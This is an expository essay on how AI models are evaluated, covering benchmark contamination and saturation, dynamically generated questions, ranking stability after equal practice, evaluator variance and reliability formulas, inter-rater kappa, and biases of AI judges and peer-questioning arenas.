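In the model, the remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding and filling gaps in its coverage. It could learn about them from user complaints, accident reports or audits. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI systems that had answered 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They summarised the questions as eight underlying skills and had the evaluator begin with tasks covering only four. With no corrections, the loss kept growing throughout the 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of its task mix towards gaps each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

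Real developers have less reason to specialise than the simulated one. Their customers notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, and general training can improve many skills at once. The simulated developer has a fixed capacity to divide among skills. Real evaluators are also slower to add tests than in the simulation. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

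Private benchmarks are also harder for the public to audit, as Truong and colleagues accept. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro only because they could read its tasks. One compromise is to publish old tasks and keep replacing them, as First Proof does with its batches, though developers can learn from each published batch what the next might contain.

### Questions generated at test time

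Some researchers want to get rid of fixed question sets altogether. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* argues for programs that generate new questions each time someone runs a test. Its argument goes like this:

1. Scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when testers reorder the answers, rephrase the questions or add irrelevant details, although the meaning stays the same.
2. A model with a robust understanding of the material wouldn't be so fragile, so these benchmarks partly reward memory and familiar wording.
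3. This is an unavoidable result of using fixed questions when developers train models on much of the web.
4. If a program creates the questions at test time, no model can have seen them before.
5. The remaining problems with generated tests can be solved, but those of fixed tests can't.

Fragile scores are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem. An irrelevant detail can make a question harder for people too, and a change of format can alter the scoring, as may have happened when researchers reworded the WinoGrande questions. The best models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems in GSM1k as on GSM8K. Some models clearly relied on familiar material, but that doesn't show that most of a typical GSM8K score came from it.

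The claim about web training applies to published questions, but a fixed set can be kept secret, as ARC Prize does with its competition games. If entrants submitted often enough, their scores could still leak information about the secret questions, though much more slowly than publishing them would.

Generating new questions prevents a model from memorising the exact ones it will face. The main objection is that the model can learn the generator's pattern instead. For example, a program might produce problems in which someone fills $x$ boxes with $y$ pencils each and then gives away $z$ pencils, with new names and numbers every time. A model that has learned to calculate $xy - z$ will get them all right, even if it can't solve a problem with a different structure.

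Sometimes a test should reward learning the pattern. A program that generates long multiplication problems with random numbers is hard to game, because a model has to learn to multiply to do well. Learning the pattern is a concern when people draw a broader conclusion than the generated problems support, for instance if they treat success on problems about pencils and boxes as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

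There is little direct evidence on how quickly models learn such patterns. Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks built from templates to saturate sooner, but found no significant difference between the 14 templated benchmarks and the other 46. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also new. It is more worrying that models were probably trained on imitations of ARC-AGI's older puzzles, since a developer could imitate another test in the same way without access to its generator.

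*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) proposed criteria for dynamic benchmarks and found that no existing benchmark fully met them. That is a reason to doubt that the remaining problems can be solved, but it doesn't show that a better design is impossible. LiveBench's index of 0.99 illustrates a different limit, which is that new questions can keep a test free of leaked answers without making it better at separating models of similar ability.

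*LLMEval-Fair* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a dynamic test of nearly 60 models over 30 months. The test detected contamination that fixed benchmarks had missed, and its rankings were stable. But fixed benchmarks can also produce stable rankings, even when their scores are wrong.

### Rankings that hold up when scores don't

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He agrees with most of the usual criticisms, but in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he asks why benchmarks still helped researchers make so much progress. He answers that the useful result of a benchmark is how it ranks models, because the ranking often carries over to other data even though the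 scores don't.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. Models scored lower on the rebuilt version of ImageNet, the photograph collection, but Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that they stayed in almost the same order. A harder test set can therefore lower every model's score without changing which models are ahead.

A more demanding test used ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to be similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of subjects such as frogs and trucks, also largely agree with those on ImageNet.

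Every model in the ImageNot experiment had the same training data. Language models are trained on different data, and one may do better only because its developer prepared it for the test. For example, Math-Shepherd narrowly beat Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but fell well behind it on GSM1k. Leakage or practice that affects every model equally may not change their ranking, but unequal preparation can reverse it.

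Hardt's solution is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They trained a copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions, then ran the test. A model that has already practised a lot should gain less from this than one that hasn't.

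They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The average across benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two rankings disagree on a share $(1-\tau)/2$ of model pairs, so disagreements fell from about 24% of pairs to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The ranking from Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average $\tau$ against the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

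Another result suggests that the extra training revealed an existing difference between the models rather than simply making them more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text from 2025 before they gave it any practice. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure matched the later benchmark rankings well, with an average tau of 0.78.

These results may not carry over to the leading models. The study's models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of the pairs should have been easy to put in order, whereas the leading models are much closer in ability. Many companies also make it hard for outsiders to train their models, and many newer benchmarks have no practice questions. Equal practice doesn't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test answers. Testing models after equal practice measures how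 good they could become at a task, which is more useful to a company that plans to adapt a model than to someone who wants to use it as it is.

Hardt identifies another problem with rankings that combine many tasks. Adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose only models A and B are ranked, and A beats B on two of three tasks. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two more models are added that finish last on the two tasks A won but land between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

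Even a correct ranking can't show that the best model is good enough, since the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to use. Koyejo compares a benchmark that gets the order right to a compass, which is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model. A wrong choice there may waste a training run. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model into hospitals needs something closer to a certificate, because a mistake could harm patients.

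## How far a verdict depends on the evaluator

When several people each question several AI models and mark every model out of 100, the marks differ partly because some models are better than others. They also differ because some evaluators are stricter with every model, and because an evaluator may be hard on one model, perhaps because they dislike its style or happen to find its weak spot. The size of each effect is measured by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let $V_M$ be the variance from the models and $V_E$ the variance from the evaluators' general strictness. $V_{ME}$ is the variance from everything else, including chance and effects specific to one evaluator and one model.

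### Letting the same people test every model

The reliability of an average mark is the share of its variance that comes from the models. A reliability of 1 would mean that the evaluators made no difference. If the same $n$ evaluators test every model, the reliability is

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{ME}/n}.$$

If each model has $n$ evaluators of its own, it is

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + (V_E + V_{ME})/n}.$$

$V_E$ drops out of the first formula because an evaluator who takes ten points off every model's score doesn't change the models' order. But if a strict evaluator tests model A and a lenient one tests model B, the difference in strictness raises B's score relative to A's.

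Suppose $V_M = 25$, $V_E = 100$ and $V_{ME} = 50$. Models then typically differ from the average by 5 points, evaluators differ in strictness by 10, and everything else adds about 7. With one evaluator per model, the reliability is $25/75 = 0.33$ if the same person tests every model, and $25/175 = 0.14$ if a different person tests each one.

| Evaluators per model | Same people for every model | Different people for each model |
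|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Reaching 0.8, a common threshold, takes 8 evaluators if each tests every model, or 24 for each model if each tests only one. For five models, that is 40 sessions with 8 people or 120 sessions with 120 people. An organiser should therefore have the same people test every model if possible. The order should be random, because an evaluator who has just found a trick that works on one model will probably try it on the next.

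If sharing isn't possible, a statistical correction can help. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating each judge's strictness together with each model's ability. This requires some overlap in the models the judges score. If the strictest judge has scored only model A, nobody can tell whether A's low marks are due to the judge or the model.

Using the same evaluators for every model helps with ranking the models but not with deciding whether each one passes. If all eight evaluators happen to be strict, they can put the models in the right order and still fail a model that deserved to pass. In the example, a model's average mark from eight evaluators has a standard error of $\sqrt{150/8}$, or about 4.3 points, whether or not the same people tested the other models.

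### What the error bar on a fixed test leaves out

A model that gets 80% of 500 questions right has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. In the invented example, one evaluator's mark would have a standard error of about 12 points, so the fixed test looks far more precise. But the 1.8 points cover only the luck of the draw, as if the test's makers had picked their 500 questions at random from a much larger pool.

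Makers seldom do that. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 12.3% took their questions entirely from whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's authors chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score says little about how a model copes with awkward ones. (For someone who cares only about those 500 questions, the 1.8 points are actually too many, as NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains, because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty.)

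The figure also applies to only one test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games with one setup and 99.9% with another, and an error bar calculated from either run would not account for the difference. Whether this variation counts as error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a good fit between a model and the software around it is useful information for someone choosing a complete system, but a source of error for someone ranking the models alone.

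A benchmark's standard error does not account for grading faults. If a grading program rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that should score 80% will score about 72%. If the standard error is about two points, the grading error is four times as large, and it would still be about eight points with 50,000 questions.

A fixed benchmark is in some ways like a single evaluator whose strictness and taste its makers set in advance. Its strictness doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every model, but a bias towards a particular kind of model does, and only using other benchmarks can average that bias out. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt compared rankings from 24 benchmarks and found that they disagreed on about a quarter of model pairs before the models had equal practice.

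### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report how often graders agree, but two careless graders can agree often if nearly every answer is acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they give the same verdict on 90. By chance they would both pass 81 and both fail 1, so the expected agreement is $p_e = 0.82$ and Cohen's kappa is $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. Each grader fails ten answers, but only five of those are the same. If each passed 50 answers instead, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

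Recent studies of AI output have found anything from weak to very good agreement between evaluators. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) covers a chatbot that explains policies to students. *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers AI-written surveys of research, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers replies to people seeking emotional support.

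| Study | What people judged | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an answer met each point of a marking scheme | 0.82 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether the chatbot's sources supported its answer | 0.87 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether the answer was correct | 0.60 |
| *DeepSurvey* | Which of two surveys was better | 0.70 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | How soothing a reply was | 0.80 |
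| *What Users Cannot See* | How far it reframed the problem | 0.69 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | How far it endorsed the user | 0.40 |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the samples were small and the chatbot and emotional-support studies used versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses. The 0.40 for endorsement comes from two experts and 60 replies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, the same graders in the same study agreed much more on some questions than on others. Agreement among Anthropic's red-team reviewers was only 0.32.

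A single unusual grader can also lower measured agreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.47. With one examiner left out, the other two reached 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

Evaluators can disagree about many individual comparisons and still rank models in the same order. Jha's *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two experts and two ordinary online workers judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even where both experts agreed and both workers agreed, the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. Yet the experts and workers ranked the six models identically, because most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

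The two groups ranked the six models in the same order partly by luck. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the order would be 86%, and with 20 it would be nearly certain. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts are independent, and six models are too few to check the second assumption well. But public leaderboards list many more than ten models, often very close together.

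### Five people who missed one article in 300

Whether experience helps evaluators seems to depend on the kind of experience. Knowing a lot about language models didn't help the students in *Judging the Judges* spot a machine in conversation, but frequently using one for writing made a large difference in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Paid participants in that study judged whether English non-fiction articles came from a person or an AI model. Half of the 300 articles were AI-written, each with the same title as a human one.

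In a study by Russell and colleagues, four participants who never used language models for writing did little better than guessing at which articles were AI-written. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI-written ones and about 52% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. A fifth participant, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who also did well. The majority vote of the five experienced participants was wrong on only one of 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

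The result is decent evidence that the experience mattered, because the researchers chose the last four for their background and not their scores. But it comes from only nine people. The task also suited experts, since a whole article gives more clues than a few chat messages and its author couldn't adapt to the reader.

The individuals were much less dependable than the group. One caught between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in the first three batches, but only 17% when the articles came from OpenAI's o1-Pro, a model released during the study. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same person caught none. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Another reader mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing in the batch that tested Claude. So even skilled evaluators can have a large $V_{ME}$,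 and it can go unnoticed until they judge a new model's output.

The majority vote worked because the five evaluators rarely misjudged the same article. On average, each was wrong about 9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on one or two of the 300 articles, which is about what happened. The evaluators looked for different things, such as overused words, the names of invented people, or quotations that all sounded alike.

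Skill helps less when there is no correct answer. Jha's experts disagreed on half of their comparisons, and the experts who read the emotional-support replies hardly agreed about endorsement. But experts can still be better than the alternatives. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed ratings of news summaries from 16 systems. For experts, the variance from particular pairings of rater and system was 0.34 times the variance between systems, compared with 0.67 times for online workers. By the first formula, one expert who read a very large number of summaries would reach a reliability of $1/1.34 = 0.75$, and an online worker who did the same would reach 0.60. The workers' figure is rough because their ratings barely distinguished the systems.

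### AI models as judges

More of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used AI judges (17.1%) than human ones (13.0%). An AI judge can mark thousands of answers overnight, and the same judge can mark every model's answers, so its strictness doesn't affect the ranking. On the news summaries, Anand found a ratio of 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, compared with 0.34 for the experts. In the Thai bar exam study, AI judges agreed with each other more than examiners did, with an average kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.47.

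Running one judge on unlimited questions would average out the chance part of $V_{ME}$, but not the judge's leaning towards particular models. Anand used about 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5 to estimate the highest reliability a single judge could reach on four sets of questions. The limit was between 0.60 and 0.79 for a panel of nine judges that included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and between 0.80 and 0.93 for the six current models. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, as voters on Chatbot Arena do, the limit rose to 0.99. That part of the study had only 11 systems, but the lower end of its margin of error was 0.93, equal to the best result from scoring.

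When an evaluator chooses between two answers, their order affects the verdict. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The typical improvement in the published studies that Anand collected was 7 points, so failing to control the order could create or hide an improvement of that size. Jha found that three smaller judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments but adds little work.

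AI judges also favour long answers. Length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public question sets, though, as on Chatbot Arena, longer answers may deserve some of that advantage. The link disappeared on questions that set a strict length or format, so a test designer can avoid most of the problem. Judges' preference for their own style mattered less, explaining under 5% of the variance from judges' leanings, but Anand's judges came from only two companies.

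The formulas can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge likes long answers, they all give wordy models higher marks, and the formulas count this as a real difference between models. On the news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability, which reflects how well a panel reproduces its own ranking, from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 on Kendall's $\tau$.

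For the same reason, adding AI judges may help less than adding people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models check replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote reached 0.74, no better than the best judge. If half of the variance in each judge's errors comes from errors they all share, using nine judges instead of one removes only 44% of the variance, compared with 89% if their errors are independent. Using judges from different companies should help somewhat, since Anand found that openly available judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them.

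AI judges can look more consistent than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time and matched a different AI judge 76% of the time. Anand's first attempt to measure repeatability failed because the service returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of cases, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. When Jha changed only the required answer format, a judge agreed with its earlier verdicts 47% of the time.

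### Models that question one another

AI models can also improvise the questions. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models tested each other over 3,600 rounds. In each round, the questioner sees how its opponent has done so far and writes a new question, with a reference answer and a way to check it. Three non-competing AI judges must all accept the question before the opponent sees it, and then grade the reply by majority vote. The questioner gains up to a point if the opponent gets a valid question wrong, and loses a point if the judges reject the question.

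Models that answered questions well did not always write good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was given, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote, a higher share than for any other model. Some rejected questions had a reference answer that contradicted the working. In others, the model had found a flaw and corrected its reasoning but left the question unchanged.

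The weaknesses the questioners found were often real. Chen and colleagues noted the subjects in which a model made mistakes during the first half of its games against an opponent, then looked at new questions in the second half. When the same questioner returned to those subjects, the model failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it hadn't made mistakes. With questions from other models, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. A weakness that appears under a different questioner is unlikely to be the result of one odd question. But the gap was smaller in absolute terms with other questioners, so the weaknesses found may depend partly on who is asking.

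Each model answered questions from the nine others, which is close to the shared design in the first formula but not identical, because no model questioned itself. GPT-5.5 was both the most effective questioner and the most accurate answerer, at 98.6%, but it was not tested on its own questions.

LivingArena's ranking changed little when Chen and colleagues fixed the subjects or gave the questioners less advice on strategy. They also ran the same ten models through Auto-Arena, in which two models answer a question and criticise each other before a panel of AI judges picks a winner, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.02. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Auto-Arena and seventh in LivingArena. Some of the difference is by design, since LivingArena gives points for writing good questions. But the correlation was 0.55 on the Auto-Arena questions where judges had supplied a reference answer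 and −0.24 on the rest, which suggests that the judges' taste also affected the results.

Human experts have not systematically checked the LivingArena questions. If all three judges make the same factual error, they can accept a wrong reference answer and mark a correct reply as a failure. Other questioners that make the same error could then reproduce that failure, making it look like a real weakness.

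### The missing measurements

Researchers, including Anand, have measured the variances needed to judge a ranking when graders all mark the same answers. Anand did so for experts, online workers and AI models. Nobody seems to have published $V_E$ and $V_{ME}$ for people who make up their own questions. These could be much larger than for graders, because improvising evaluators differ in what they ask as well as in how they judge the replies. The 8 and 24 evaluators in the example therefore only illustrate the calculation and don't indicate how many a real test needs.

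None of these sources shows how far a verdict depends on the individual evaluator. LLaMA's results differed between two groups of Turing test interrogators, but a gap between groups doesn't show how much individuals differ. The red-team reviewers only graded finished transcripts, and frequent voters on Chatbot Arena judged each model too few times. LivingArena comes closest, with a correlation of 0.81 between the models' patterns of errors in the two halves of the tournament. However, its evaluators were AI models, and the same ones took part in both halves.

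*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often leave out which rater gave which rating, and nobody can calculate either variance without that information. NIST recorded 508 conversations in its pilot and had seven annotators label them, but it lists measuring uncertainty as future work.

A study to measure this would be fairly simple. Ten people could each test the same five models twice, in random order and without knowing which model they were talking to. Comparing a person's two sessions with the same model would show how much of $V_{ME}$ is chance. Anand ran every AI judge three times for the same reason. At an hour per session, the study would take 100 hours of questioning, about four times what the Kurzweil–Kapor rules require for a single machine.
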